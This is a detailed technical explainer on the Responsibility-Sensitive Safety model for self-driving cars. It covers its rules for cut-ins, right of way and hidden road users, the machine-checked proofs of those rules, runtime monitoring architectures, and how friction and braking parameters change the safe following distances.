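The December 2017 version also requires the ego vehicle to brake if another car ignores the lateral response and ends up in front of it, even though the ego vehicle has done nothing wrong. It must start braking no later than one response time after the other car first enters its path. This "minimal evasive effort" has its own minimum braking rate, which Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* describes only as moderate. The purpose is to stop a dangerous situation from lasting. Without this duty, the ego vehicle could keep driving a few metres behind the other car indefinitely, because its lateral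 response doesn't include braking.

A car in front has a similar duty when the car behind it has come too close. It must stop any sideways movement and then hold its position in the lane. The follower has to brake, but if it brakes too weakly, a leader drifting across the road could make the crash worse or harder to avoid.

### An unsafe cut-in, from first movement to verdict

Suppose that in the cut-in described above, the other car starts 25 metres ahead, both cars travel at 20 m/s, and the other driver ignores the rules. After its response time, the other car keeps moving sideways at a steady 0.64 m/s.

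| Time | What happens | What the rules require |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The other car begins to move right | Nothing, because the lateral distance is safe |
| 1.2 s | The lateral distance becomes unsafe | Both response times begin |
| 2.2 s | The ego vehicle's response time ends | It must not move left, and it is keeping straight |
| 3.2 s | The other car's response time ends, with 48 cm left between the two cars' sides | The other car must brake laterally at 0.8 m/s² or more |
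| 3.9 s | The other car enters the ego vehicle's path and brakes at 8 m/s² | The ego vehicle has one second to respond |
| 4.9 s | The ego vehicle's second is over | The ego vehicle must brake |

If the other driver had followed the proper response at 3.2 seconds, their car would have stopped moving sideways with 22.5 centimetres to spare, but more than half a metre over the lane line. The proper response is meant to prevent the collision and does not require either car to stay in its lane.

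As it is, the other car fails to brake laterally at 3.2 seconds, which makes it responsible for any crash that follows. The ego vehicle shares responsibility only if it does not brake at 4.9 seconds, because then it has also failed to respond properly. RSS treats each car as either responsible or not, without dividing the blame into percentages.

Suppose the minimum braking rate for the evasive effort is 4 m/s² and the ego vehicle brakes at exactly that rate. It hits the other car at about 45 km/h but is blameless under the 2017 rules, even though braking at 8 m/s² would have stopped it 5 metres short. The 2018 version includes a duty to avoid a crash where possible, which braking at 4 m/s² would not meet.

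Hasuo's introduction to the model, *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, compares a reckless cut-in to a comet. A car that a comet hits is not responsible for the collision, and in the proof a reckless driver is the same kind of exception. But cut-ins, unlike comet strikes, happen every day, so the rules still require a car to try to avoid a collision when somebody cuts in.

The verdict depends heavily on the parameters. With Intel's values, the ego vehicle needs 65.8 metres, so it is unsafe for the other car to cut in 50 metres ahead. With a response time of half a second and acceleration of up to 3 m/s², the safe distance at this speed is 43.2 metres. The same cut-in is then safe, and if the other car brakes and the ego vehicle hits it, the ego vehicle is responsible. Near the threshold, a difference of one metre can shift responsibility from one driver to the other.

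The US road safety agency NHTSA had compiled 37 types of situation that lead to crashes, covering 99.4 per cent of crashes involving light vehicles. Mobileye applied the 2017 rules to all of them except those with only one road user, such as a loss of control. It wanted to show that the rules' verdicts match human judgement, but it compared them only with its own sense of what people would say.

Its overtaking cases show how responsibility can differ between two similar crashes. Two cars approach each other at 25 m/s, and with the values used earlier for oncoming vehicles, the longitudinal safe distance is 230.6 metres. If one car pulls out to overtake when they are 200 metres apart, the longitudinal distance is already unsafe, so the lateral distance becomes unsafe last. The overtaking car must move back, and it is responsible if it does not. If it pulls out at 300 metres, the lateral distance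 becomes unsafe first, and the situation becomes dangerous only when the gap shrinks to 230.6 metres. Both cars must then brake, and if neither does, both are responsible. The driver who stayed in the correct lane shares responsibility because there was enough time to stop.

### Limits on behaviour, not on physics

This works only if the other car stays within the assumed limits until its response time is over. A car can easily accelerate sideways at much more than 0.2 m/s². But Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat the maximum longitudinal and lateral accelerations, like the leader's maximum braking, as limits on reasonable behaviour, not necessarily on what a car can physically do. A driver who exceeds one of these limits in a dangerous situation immediately becomes responsible.

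Under RSS, a distance is safe if a collision would require somebody to behave unreasonably, even if a collision is still physically possible. The lateral limit shows this most clearly, because Intel derived it from lane widths and not from measurements of tyres or steering. Similarly, Mobileye limits pedestrians' acceleration to 2 m/s² in its examples, while noting that the sprinter Usain Bolt's is estimated at 3.09 m/s².

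The industry has since taken up the same idea outside RSS. IEEE, a professional body that publishes technical standards, covers the assumptions that safety models make about other road users in its standard 2846. According to IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022), the standard defines a minimum set of assumptions about "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, expressed in terms of how road users move. In 2024 IEEE published a guide to applying these assumptions, and in 2025 it approved an amendment to the standard.

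The lateral and longitudinal distances both depend on such limits, so Ruan and colleagues recalculate them when they judge whether a crash was avoidable.

### Right of way is given, not taken

Only the longitudinal and lateral distances have explicit formulas in the final version. The right-of-way rules apply the same patterns of acceleration and braking to crossing roads, but as a series of checks. The rule for hidden road users lists the assumptions a car may make, and the rule for evasion requires the car to look for a way to avoid the crash.

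The lateral formula is too cautious at a T-junction. A car approaching on the side road is moving sideways at high speed relative to the main road, so the lateral distance would be unsafe long before it arrived. A car on the main road would then have to slow down for every vehicle approaching a stop sign. RSS therefore measures each car's movement along its own route and considers three ways the longitudinal distance can be safe.

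The distance is safe if the side-road car can stop before it enters the main road, even if it accelerates during its response time and then brakes at the minimum rate. The main-road car can carry on as normal, and the side-road car must brake if the situation becomes dangerous.

If the side-road car can no longer stop in time but is closer to the crossing point than the main-road car, it counts as the car in front. The distance is then safe as long as the main-road car could stop behind it. Once the distance is no longer safe, the main-road car must brake even though it has priority, and the side-road car may drive on, which formalizes the principle that "right of way is given, not taken".

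The remaining check covers cases such as a car creeping forward from a stop sign. RSS calculates the earliest and latest times each car could reach the crossing point, and the distance is safe if the two periods do not overlap. If they begin to overlap, both cars must brake.

Suppose the ego vehicle is driving along the main road at 14 m/s (50 km/h) when a car rolls through the stop sign 60 metres ahead at 5 m/s. With Intel's values, the ego vehicle needs at most 54 metres to stop, so the distance is safe when the other car comes out. If the ego vehicle hits the other car, the ego vehicle is responsible. The other car is not responsible, because the rules placed no limits on it.

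Mobileye concedes that most people would also blame the driver who ran the stop sign, but says RSS is supposed to be strict with the self-driving car and will never clear it where people would blame it. This is a good answer when the self-driving car is on the main road. But if the self-driving car rolls through the stop sign, the same rule clears it and blames the human driver who failed to brake. Mobileye would presumably reply that a self-driving car always stops at stop signs, as its *RSS Explained* (2019) says, but then the verdict is reasonable because of traffic law rather than RSS.

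Traffic lights need no separate rule, because a green light gives a route priority over routes with a red light. The same applies to a pedestrian who crosses against a red light. The car must brake if the pedestrian steps out at a safe distance, but it is not responsible for a crash if the pedestrian steps out closer than that.

These checks determine only when a car must give way, so people can still disagree about when it should choose to. In an example from Mobileye, one person thinks it is safer for a self-driving car to yield at an intersection, while another thinks it is safer for the car to go first and keep traffic moving. There is no clear definition of an error in such a case.

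### Hidden cars and pedestrians

A driver who has hit someone often says "but I couldn't see him", and the usual answer is that the driver should have been more careful. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted to define how careful a driver must be. Under the most cautious policy, which assumes that every hidden spot contains a vehicle moving at the worst possible speed, no car could ever pull out from behind a building, since a hidden car could always be moving fast enough to arrive too soon.

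The 2018 version requires a car to assume that any hidden spot may contain a road user moving at any possible speed, except where this would involve an "unreasonable situation". Speed can make a situation unreasonable. In an example from 2017, a car leaving a car park on a narrow street with a 30 km/h limit may assume that nobody on the street drives faster than 60 km/h. The assumed speed affects how far the driver needs to see. With Intel's values for a human driver, a car may need 110 metres to stop from 60 km/h, compared with 53 metres from 30 km/h. The emerging car has to creep forward until it can see far enough.

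The 2017 version had a separate rule for a child who runs out from between parked cars, because the ordinary distances made driving too slow. Mobileye puts the safe distance for a child running at 10 km/h at roughly 15 metres, more than the width of most residential streets. A car passing parked vehicles would therefore need to be able to stop before the spot where a child might appear, even though its camera would see the child only from 0.3 metres before that spot. The car would have to drive at less than 1 m/s, even if it were 5 metres to the side of the parked cars.

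The figure of 15 metres appears to be a mistake. Mobileye says it used the same parameters as for a standing pedestrian: a response time of half a second, and acceleration and braking of 2 m/s². These give the stated 50 centimetres for the standing pedestrian, but only about 5.2 metres for the running child. The argument still holds, narrowly, for a car 5 metres from the parked vehicles.

To allow faster driving, the 2017 version cleared the car of responsibility on two conditions. It must not have accelerated after the child came into view and must have braked once its response time was over. It must also have been slower than the child, on average, between the child's appearance and the collision. These conditions lead to an explicit speed limit for a car that passes at a lateral distance x from the hidden spot, with response time ρ and minimum braking b:

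v = b(√(ρ² + 2x/b) − ρ)

With a response time of half a second and braking of 4 m/s², the limit is 4.6 m/s (17 km/h) at 5 metres and 2.5 m/s (9 km/h) at 2 metres. These speeds are plausible for a street where children play, but the reasoning behind them is harder to accept, because the faster the child runs, the more easily the car escapes responsibility. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say this agrees with common sense, but many people would surely not blame a child for running faster than the car. The final version drops the formula and treats hidden pedestrians like hidden cars, with limits on how fast they may reasonably enter the road.

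The other kind of unreasonable situation can arise only through someone else's improper behaviour. Suppose the ego vehicle is following a car on a motorway, and that car hides a third one stopped in the lane ahead. At the last moment, the car in front swerves around the stopped car. To guard against this, the ego vehicle would always have to keep its full stopping distance from the car in front, which at 30 m/s is 45 metres even with braking of 10 m/s² and no response time. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider this distance excessive because drivers commonly leave less. The ego vehicle may instead assume that the car in front is keeping a safe distance from whatever lies ahead. If so, the ego vehicle can stop behind the car in front.

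If the assumption is wrong, a crash can occur for which nobody is clearly responsible. The ego vehicle was entitled to its assumption, and the car that swerved responded improperly to the stationary car but was not part of the collision. The final version of the paper acknowledges this gap. When no road users are hidden, every collision has at least one responsible party.

Other planners make more cautious assumptions. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) simulates a car approaching the crest of a hill with a stationary vehicle hidden behind it. A planner that considered only visible vehicles could not stop in time. The proposed planner slows down before the crest so that it can stop if anything is there. RSS sets lower and upper limits on the speeds it assumes, and whether it would require the same depends on the lower limit. If regulators set that limit above zero for a motorway,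 a car may assume that nothing is standing still behind the crest.

### Avoiding a crash that somebody else caused

The minimal evasive effort in the 2017 version applied to only a few situations and required little. The 2018 version replaces it with the general duty in the fifth rule. In the motorway example, the ego vehicle must swerve around the stationary car if the next lane is free. If there is a car in that lane, the ego vehicle must brake as well as it can.

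*RSS Explained* limits the duty to crashes that a car can "safely and legally" avoid, whereas the 2018 paper allows the duty to override traffic law.

This rule is the hardest to implement in software. To check whether an evasive manoeuvre will work, a car has to predict where the others will be during the manoeuvre and identify where there is road to drive on. Intel's library does neither, so it never starts an evasive manoeuvre and only limits movement in the dangerous direction. The driving policy can still brake harder or change lanes faster if it finds a better way to avoid a crash.

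The omission also affects how the library handles right of way. If a car on a side road could have stopped in time but does not, the library does not require the car with priority to brake. Intel acknowledges this. A car could therefore pass all of the library's checks while driving into another that had ignored a stop sign.

*Universally Safe Swerve Manoeuvres for Autonomous Driving* (2020) calculates how much longitudinal distance a car needs to swerve while staying a safe distance from the other vehicles around it, and compares this with braking. The result depends on how hard the car may steer. Intel's limits are a maximum of 0.2 m/s² for lateral acceleration and a minimum of 0.8 m/s² for lateral braking. At exactly those rates, a car takes five seconds to move 2 metres to the side. At 20 m/s it would travel 100 metres in that time, twice the distance it needs to stop when braking at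 4 m/s². If both lateral rates are 2 m/s², the swerve takes two seconds and 40 metres, which is shorter than braking at 4 m/s² but longer than the 25 metres needed to stop at 8 m/s². An emergency swerve therefore needs a much higher lateral acceleration limit than the one that describes reasonable driving within a lane.

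## What has been proved about the rules

The central theorem of RSS is that no collision occurs if all road users follow the rules, an outcome Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call "utopia". They prove the theorem for a road whose lanes are all parallel, such as a motorway, when every car makes the proper response to every dangerous situation. The lanes may bend, because the paper measures positions along and across the lane rather than on a map.

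In a single lane, a following car that responds properly never hits the car in front, as long as the car in front brakes no harder than the assumed maximum and does not reverse. This holds whatever the cars behind the following car do, although one of them may still run into it.

### From one safe moment to the next

The proof considers two cars, one following the other in a single lane. The rear car may not set off while the situation is dangerous, so the drive starts in a safe situation. If the situation never becomes dangerous after that, the cars cannot collide, because they would have to come dangerously close before they touched.

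If the situation becomes dangerous, the follower starts its proper response just as the gap drops below the safe distance. That distance is large enough for the response to prevent a collision until the gap is safe again or the follower has stopped. A stopped follower must wait until the danger is over before setting off again. In both cases the situation is safe again, so by induction the same reasoning covers every later dangerous situation. With several lanes, the danger can also pass because the cars have stopped approaching each other, either along the lane or across it.

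The proof covers only two cars at a time, so it holds in heavy traffic only if a car's duties towards different neighbours never conflict. In a single lane they don't conflict, because each duty is only an upper limit on acceleration and the car can obey the strictest one. If a further rule required drivers to speed up when someone approached fast from behind, a driver with a braking car in front would have to speed up and slow down at once, and the proof would fail.

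Koopman and colleagues found a flaw in the original distance formula that also affects the theorem. In their example, both cars obey the rules and still collide, so with that formula the theorem is reliable only if the follower's minimum braking rate is no higher than the leader's maximum.

### How a check made now covers the next few seconds

The safe distance works because it protects a second, shorter distance, which is the gap the follower would need if it started braking at once:

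v₁²/(2b₁) − v₂²/(2b₂)

In the earlier example, both cars travel at 25 m/s, the follower brakes at 4 m/s² and the leader at 8 m/s². The safe distance is 61.6 metres and the no-delay distance is 39.1 metres. Suppose the cars start at the safe distance, and the leader brakes as hard as the model allows while the follower accelerates at 3 m/s² for its half-second response time. The gap shrinks to 60.2 metres. Because the follower is now faster and the leader slower, the no-delay distance rises to exactly the same value.

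From then on the follower brakes too, and the gap and the no-delay distance shrink at the same rate until both reach zero and the cars stand bumper to bumper. If the follower brakes harder or the leader brakes more gently, some gap remains. The gap never falls below the no-delay distance in any of these cases, so it never becomes negative. A statement that is true at the start and stays true through every step is called an invariant, and finding one is often the hardest part of such a proof.

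### What a car promises and what it expects

In *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, Hasuo describes every safety rule as a condition paired with a response. The condition may use only current quantities, such as positions and speeds, so that a car can check it instantly. The response is a way of driving, typically until the car has stopped. The pair must ensure that no collision follows if the car starts the response at any moment when the condition is true. Hasuo compares the condition to a precondition in programming. If a precondition is true when the program starts, the program will run safely.

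No pair could meet this requirement without assumptions about other drivers, as the car boxed in on the motorway shows. Hasuo takes these assumptions from the five common-sense rules, so the safety proof assumes that other vehicles obey them. A separate argument has to show that the response also obeys the rules, so that other vehicles can rely on this one to do the same. Logicians call this an assume-guarantee relation.

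The safety claim has been proved mathematically for car-following. The responsibility claim rests on an informal argument, as Hasuo acknowledges, because a rule such as "do not cut in recklessly" has no exact meaning until somebody defines it for a particular situation.

Hasuo extends the result to a whole drive. There is no collision if, at every moment, either some rule's condition is true or the car is carrying out a response it began while that response's condition was true. This is hard to apply to a real car because its controller may contain machine learning and numerical optimisation, which make compliance difficult to prove, and because the rules have to cover every situation the car meets.

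### Two cars in one lane

Pen-and-paper proofs can hide mistakes, so several groups have tried to have computers check the rules. In *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark*, Roohi, Kaur and colleagues (2018) wrote out the rules for any finite number of cars on a straight road, and noticed some inconsistencies in the original definitions while doing so. They then looked at nine automatic verification programs, none of which could express the problem. The proofs described below instead use interactive tools, in which a person guides the proof and the computer checks each step.

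In *Slow Down, Move Over*, Strauss and Mitsch (2023) modelled two cars in one lane, driving in the same direction or towards each other. The controllers have exact positions and speeds and make a new decision at least once per response time. Each car's acceleration stays constant between decisions, and the model leaves out tyre friction.

Proofs in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine computer control with continuous motion, show that the rules prevent collisions in both cases and that the safe distances are minimal. If the cars start even slightly closer, some behaviour that the model allows ends in a crash. The printed formula for the follower's distance has ½a where it should have ½aρ². This is almost certainly a misprint, because with the printed term both theorems could be true only for a response time of exactly one second.

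The proved model permits a range of accelerations, but a working controller has to choose one. Strauss and Mitsch proved that a simple controller, which always picks the most extreme values allowed while the gap is safe, stays within this range, so the safety proof also covers it. This step is called refinement. They also gave rules for translating such controllers into Python and proved that the translation adds no new behaviour, ignoring rounding errors.

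Testing helps when a controller fails the refinement step. In one simulation, the follower had a faulty controller that kept accelerating for one step too long. A monitor derived from the proved model raised an alarm at that step, and the follower later hit the leader. Braking at the alarm would have prevented the crash. Strauss and Mitsch report no errors in RSS itself.

### Longer queues and sideways movement

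In *Modeling and Analysing Cyber-Physical Systems in HOL-CSP*, Crisafulli, Taha and Wolff found fault with the original proof. They modelled cars as processes running in parallel and checked their proofs with Isabelle, a general-purpose proof assistant. In their model, every car has perfect sensors, stays in its lane and follows the same strategy. Each car chooses an acceleration that RSS permits and holds it for an interval shorter than the response time, and no other force affects the car.

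They object that the original argument compares the order of the cars only at the start and end of an interval, so it doesn't rule out the follower passing through the leader and dropping back in between. This criticism seems only partly fair. The 2018 version does argue that, in the worst case, the gap is smallest either at the start or when both cars have stopped, but it barely covers the milder cases. Crisafulli and colleagues nevertheless proved the theorem for two cars in a straight lane in about 700 lines, using the no-delay distance as their invariant, and extended the proof to any number of cars in a queue with about 100 more.

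They also proved that a shorter distance is safe. Their variant, RSS+, replaces the maximum acceleration in the formula with the acceleration the follower has chosen. For two cars at 80 km/h with a one-second response time, this reduces the distance from 58 metres to 42 if the follower is holding its speed. With a response time of 0.03 seconds, both formulas give 21 metres, so the variant has little benefit for a computer that responds that quickly.

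RSS+ is consistent with Strauss and Mitsch's proof that the ordinary distance is minimal, because the follower can accelerate fully during its response time in their proof but not in RSS+. But RSS+ relies on the car keeping the acceleration it chose, so the guarantee would not hold for a car that gains speed downhill, which was Intel's worry.

The lateral proof was the hardest because a car can drift left and then right without pausing, whereas a follower in a lane only has to slow down until it stops. Strauss and Mitsch left the lateral case open for this reason. Crisafulli and colleagues proved it for a row of cars side by side, which took 64 separate cases. By treating the two edges of a lane as extra cars, they could use the same proof to show that a car stays in its lane.

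They also used their proofs to design road tests. If the gap is at least the safe distance, there is nothing to test, since the car may do anything within its limits. If the gap is between the no-delay distance and the safe distance, the tester checks that the car brakes at the minimum rate or harder. They leave out gaps below the no-delay distance, where they describe a collision as inevitable, but this is true only if the follower brakes at its minimum rate and the leader at its maximum. In the example at 25 m/s, a gap of 30 metres would be excluded, yet the follower could easily avoid a crash by braking at 8 m/s².

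### Goal-Aware RSS and pulling over

Avoiding collisions does not guarantee that a car will reach its destination. Suppose the ego vehicle has to stop at a marked point on the hard shoulder, which counts as the third of three lanes. The ego vehicle is in the first lane with another vehicle ahead, and two more are driving one behind the other in the middle lane. Ordinary RSS prevents a crash but may leave the ego vehicle stuck in the first lane until it has passed the marked point.

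Goal-Aware RSS also guarantees that the car completes the manoeuvre. Hasuo presents it in *Proving Safety of Automated Driving Vehicles* as an extension of the original RSS. Hasuo and colleagues divide the manoeuvre into stages: get ready to merge, move to the middle lane, move to the shoulder, and stop. They choose a response for each stage and then work backwards from the goal.

At 20 m/s, a car that brakes at 4 m/s² needs 50 metres to stop, so it must reach the shoulder with at least 50 metres to go. If it has 100 metres, the response is to hold its speed for 2.5 seconds and then brake for 5 seconds. The 50-metre requirement becomes part of the goal of the previous stage, which has its own requirements, and so on back to the first lane. The car can take several routes, such as merging between the two vehicles or behind both. The final condition is that at least one route is still open,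 and the response is to take it. A software tool checks each step of the reasoning.

In one demonstration by Hasuo, a car with an ordinary controller cut in dangerously. With the original RSS rules added, it drove safely but did not reach the shoulder. With the goal-aware rules, it braked, merged behind and stopped at the intended place. In another demonstration, the goal-aware car accelerated, merged in front and finished sooner than the other two versions.

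The extra guarantee depends on a stronger assumption than ordinary car-following, in which the leader may brake at any moment. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (Kobayashi, Bondu and Ishikawa, 2024) describes the three other vehicles in the scenario as all driving at constant speed. If one of the vehicles in the middle lane braked, the proof would no longer show that the ego vehicle reaches the shoulder.

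### Running the rules as software

A car can use the rules to supervise a controller that nobody has proved safe. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* recommends doing this with the simplex architecture. An advanced controller, which may use machine learning, normally drives the car. A decision module monitors the safety conditions and, when the car is about to violate them, hands control to a simple baseline controller that carries out the proper response. The advanced controller can take over again once the conditions hold by a comfortable margin.

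The proof then has to cover only the decision module and the baseline controller. In situations for which nobody has derived a rule, the advanced controller keeps operating, but without a guarantee.

The decision module must act before the condition fails. Kobayashi and colleagues worked out how early using Event-B, a method in which engineers add detail to a model in stages and prove that each stage is consistent with the one before. The module has to look two decision cycles ahead and assume that the car accelerates as hard as it can. Suppose the car in the pull-over example makes a decision every 0.1 seconds and can accelerate at 3 m/s². Within two cycles it could travel 4.1 metres and reach 20.6 m/s, from which it needs 53.0 metres to stop. The module must therefore switch when the marked point is 57.1 metres away, rather than 50.

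Kobayashi and colleagues describe in detail the proofs for the last two stages, moving to the shoulder and stopping, and outline the others. They assume no sensor errors and treat a lane change as taking a fixed time, without modelling the car's sideways position. They had to complete every proof manually because the tool's automatic provers handled real numbers poorly.

Intel's open C++ library implements some of the RSS rules, and developers can use it with simulation environments such as Baidu's Apollo. The library only sets limits that the driving policy must obey, so it is less independent than a baseline controller. The proofs above cover models of the rules, not the library's code.

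The monitor that Strauss and Mitsch used checks whether the safety proof still applies to what the car is doing. It compares the car's state before and after each step and raises an alarm if no behaviour permitted by the proved model could lead from one to the other. It can therefore detect both bad decisions by the controller and motion that does not match the model, such as weaker braking than the controller requested.

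### Which parts have machine-checked proofs

| Part of RSS | Basis | Main restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Following in one lane | Machine-checked by Strauss and Mitsch for two cars and by Crisafulli and colleagues for any number | Perfect sensing, and a minimum braking rate no higher than the maximum |
| Oncoming cars in one lane | Machine-checked by Strauss and Mitsch | Two cars with the same minimum braking rate |
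| Lateral distance | Machine-checked by Crisafulli and colleagues | Sideways movement only |
| Longitudinal and lateral rules together | Original paper's induction | Lanes that run alongside each other |
| Right of way, hidden road users and evasion | Original paper's argument | Depends on the rule |

The original formula fails for followers with better brakes. The first row does not cover this case, but the proof files by Rizaldi and Immler do. Hasuo lists a 2023 paper from the same group on the formal verification of intersection safety.

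The full theorem for several lanes depends on choosing the right response when the longitudinal and lateral distances are both unsafe. Crisafulli and colleagues proved the longitudinal and lateral rules separately and left their combination to future work, so this step relies on the original proof by induction.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that the theorem still holds when they add the duty to avoid crashes caused by others. This is true, but the theorem assumes that nobody breaks the rules, and the duty applies only when another driver has broken them, so we learn little about evasion from it. To plan an evasive manoeuvre, the car predicts that the other driver will keep the same acceleration or, if slowing down, will brake steadily to a stop. The manoeuvre may fail if the driver does something else.

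## Choosing parameter values for real roads

The proofs of RSS take the braking rates as given. If a car maker enters 4 m/s² for the follower and the road allows only 2 m/s², the theorem is still true but no longer applies to the car. Anyone who relies on the guarantee therefore has to know how hard both vehicles can brake on the stretch of road ahead.

### What limits a car's braking

The greatest braking force a car's tyres can exert is the coefficient of friction times the force pressing the car onto the road. The coefficient depends on both the tyre and the road surface. On a flat road, a coefficient of 0.8 allows braking of up to 7.8 m/s², while a coefficient of 0.05, for slick ice, allows only 0.5 m/s². Koopman and colleagues point out that the coefficient can exceed 1 for some materials. A strict proof therefore cannot cap a car's braking at 1 g (9.8 m/s²) without also restricting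 which tyres people may fit.

A downhill slope weakens braking because the car presses slightly less firmly on the road and gravity pulls it forward. With a friction coefficient of 0.4, a car can brake at 3.9 m/s² on a flat road but only 2.9 m/s² on a 10 per cent descent. On ice with a coefficient of 0.05, it cannot stop on a descent steeper than 5 per cent, so no following distance is long enough as long as the ice continues.

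Curves also use up grip, leaving less for braking. A car taking a bend with a radius of 125 metres at 25 m/s needs 5 m/s² of grip to stay on the curve. If the tyres can provide 8 m/s² in total, 6.2 m/s² remains for braking, by Pythagoras's theorem, because the two forces act at right angles. Banking can raise or lower this figure.

A car can brake less strongly than its computer predicts if its brakes are wet, worn or overheated, its tyres have low tread or high pressure, or an actuator is damaged.

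The follower knows even less about how hard the leader can brake. The leader's owner may have fitted better brakes or tyres, and even the strength of the driver's leg can affect braking. According to Koopman and colleagues, few vehicles are designed to brake above 1 g (9.8 m/s²), but Intel says that modern cars can reach 12 m/s², which is 50% more than the 8 m/s² it suggests for the leader.

In the earlier example at 25 m/s, raising the leader's braking limit from 8 to 12 m/s² increases the safe distance from 61.6 to 74.6 metres. If the follower keeps only 61.6 metres and the leader brakes at 12 m/s², a follower braking at 4 m/s² hits the leader at about 37 km/h. Braking at 4.7 m/s² would be enough to avoid the crash. The follower could easily brake that hard if its minimum rate was chosen for comfort, but might not be able to if that rate describes worn or wet brakes.

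Two cars on the same road can have different grip. Koopman and colleagues describe how, on a snowy road, the lead car could brake hard in a cleared tyre track while the follower, slightly to one side, has its tyres on ice. An average friction value for the road would be wrong for both cars.

### One following distance, dry and icy

To see how much these differences matter, Koopman and colleagues calculated safe distances for two cars at 25 m/s, with the same half-second response time and 0.3 g acceleration as in their equal-speed example. They divided each car's braking into ranges and used the worst combination in each case, with the follower at the bottom of its range and the leader at the top. These are some of the results:

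| Follower's weakest braking | Leader's hardest braking | Safe distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 g | 1 g | 16.7 m |
| 0.6 g | 1 g | 40.5 m |
| 0.3 g | 1 g | 100.1 m |
| 0.05 g (ice) | 1 g | 695.3 m |
| 0.05 g (ice) | 0.3 g | 621.0 m |

On an icy road, the required distance is about 17 times the 40.5 metres, mostly because the leader might not be on ice and could brake harder than the follower. If both cars could brake at exactly 0.05 g, the same formula would give 90 metres. Even that is longer than necessary, because tyres with so little grip could not accelerate the follower at 0.3 g. With acceleration also limited to 0.05 g, 25 metres would be enough.

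Koopman and colleagues also consider leaders that can brake harder than 1 g, with no upper limit. For this case, they give the follower's entire stopping distance, as if the leader stopped instantly, which is 72.4 metres for a follower that can brake at 0.6 g. Using Intel's 12 m/s² as the upper limit would reduce this by 26 metres, to 46.4 metres. Nearly every car on the road is within that limit, but the proof fails for the rare car that exceeds it.

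### Many small domains instead of one

Parameter values that cover every road and season have to cover icy hills, so the car would leave a kilometre in front of it even on a warm summer day. Koopman and colleagues doubt that other road users would tolerate this. In their terms, the car would lack permissiveness, the freedom to operate without violating its safety constraints.

Koopman and colleagues reject using a probability distribution for friction in the formula to find a distance that is almost always enough, because this could negate much of the benefit of having a proof. They also say that choosing a "worst" case that is only probably the worst "simply buries the problem". Sensor errors raise the same difficulty, since a run of bad measurements is always possible. Taking enough extra measurements to reduce that risk below one failure in a billion hours could be impracticable, because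 the car has to react so quickly.

Their remedy is to divide the operational design domain (the roads, weather and other conditions in which a driving system is designed to work) into micro-operational design domains, or µODDs, each with strict bounds on quantities such as friction and slope. One might cover flat, dry motorway and another icy hills. Within each µODD, the car calculates its distance from the worst case for that domain alone, and the result can be proved safe under RSS. Software switches between µODDs as its estimate of the conditions changes.

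The uncertainty is then only about whether the car has chosen the right µODD, which the car can judge from indirect evidence. It should allow for scattered ice when temperatures are freezing after recent rain, even if its sensors have detected none, and it should expect a child when a ball rolls into the street. It can also use messages from other vehicles to adjust its estimate without treating them as fact.

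A narrower domain is worth the engineering effort only if it allows a substantially shorter distance in a common situation and the car can tell when it applies. Koopman and colleagues give the example of a domain for driving at 54 to 56 miles per hour on a fairly flat, dry, divided highway. Icy patches on hills can share one broad domain, since the car will be cautious there whatever the exact slope. The car might have to apply its brakes occasionally to test whether they have weakened.

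Koopman and colleagues anticipate the objection that their scheme only moves the uncertainty elsewhere, and reply that it puts the uncertainty in a form that is easier to work with. Their reply has some merit, because engineers can take the worst case of each µODD to a test track, which they cannot do with a probability distribution. But the safety of the whole car now depends on how often it misjudges the road, and they give no error rate. They leave the mathematics of switching between domains to future work.

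Switching also has to happen early, because a car following at 40.5 metres on a dry road cannot suddenly widen that gap to 695 metres when it reaches ice. With the same assumptions about both cars, a 40.5-metre gap would be safe on the ice only if both had already slowed to about 17 km/h. Koopman and colleagues propose slowing down before a bridge in near-freezing weather. They also suggest that a new vehicle could start at less than 20 km/h in a wide range of conditions and go faster as engineers validate more µODDs.

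Two systems from 2026 instead adjust the distances continuously. *VLM-CASE* is also based on the observation that no single set of values suits all conditions. It uses a vision-language model, which interprets images and text together, to assess the surroundings. *DriveMCP*, a research prototype for driver assistance, calculates an RSS-style minimum gap from speed and estimated friction, and treats the friction estimate as uncertain in rain.

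*DriveMCP* also reads the car's signals for brake temperature, tyre pressure and anti-lock brake faults. It combines these into a separate health score and adds that to the overall risk. Overheated brakes can therefore prompt a warning, but they do not increase the minimum gap, even though they lengthen the stopping distance. The system intervenes in the driving only if the gap is too short and the expected benefit is large enough. Otherwise it just advises the driver.

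Longer safe distances also require sensors with a longer range. A safe distance of 695 metres is of little use if the car's sensors cannot detect obstacles that far away. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) notes that rain and snow lengthen braking distances, so a car has to detect obstacles earlier in bad weather.

### How many cars fit on the road

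The parameter values also affect how much traffic a road can carry. Koopman and colleagues cite a freeway simulation that Mattas and others presented in January 2019, which compared throughput under RSS with that of human drivers for various parameter values. A simple calculation shows why the choice of values matters so much. If every car is 4.5 metres long, drives at 25 m/s and keeps exactly the required gap, the number of cars passing a point each hour is 3,600 × 25 / (gap + 4.5), with the gap in metres.

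| Rule for the gap | Gap at 25 m/s | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|
| RSS with Intel's suggested values | 89.2 m | 960 |
| RSS with a 0.5-second response, follower braking at 4 m/s² | 61.6 m | 1,360 |
| Two-second rule | 50 m | 1,650 |
| RSS with a 0.5-second response, follower braking at 8 m/s² | 17.7 m | 4,050 |

These are upper limits for perfectly steady traffic, and they differ by a factor of four under the same rules. Claims that RSS blocks traffic or improves its flow therefore mean little without the parameter values. Intel itself warns that too large a difference between the minimum and maximum rates makes a car too defensive to take part in dense traffic.

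### Testing the rules on recorded driving

The most detailed results come from a Shanghai study by Hassanin, Wang and colleagues (2022), *Efficiency performance and safety evaluation of the responsibility-sensitive safety*. They took 6,146 episodes of freeway car-following, including 223 near-crashes, from recordings of ordinary drivers. They describe the RSS strategy as tending to be "overly conservative" and tried to shorten the following distance it requires without making it less safe.

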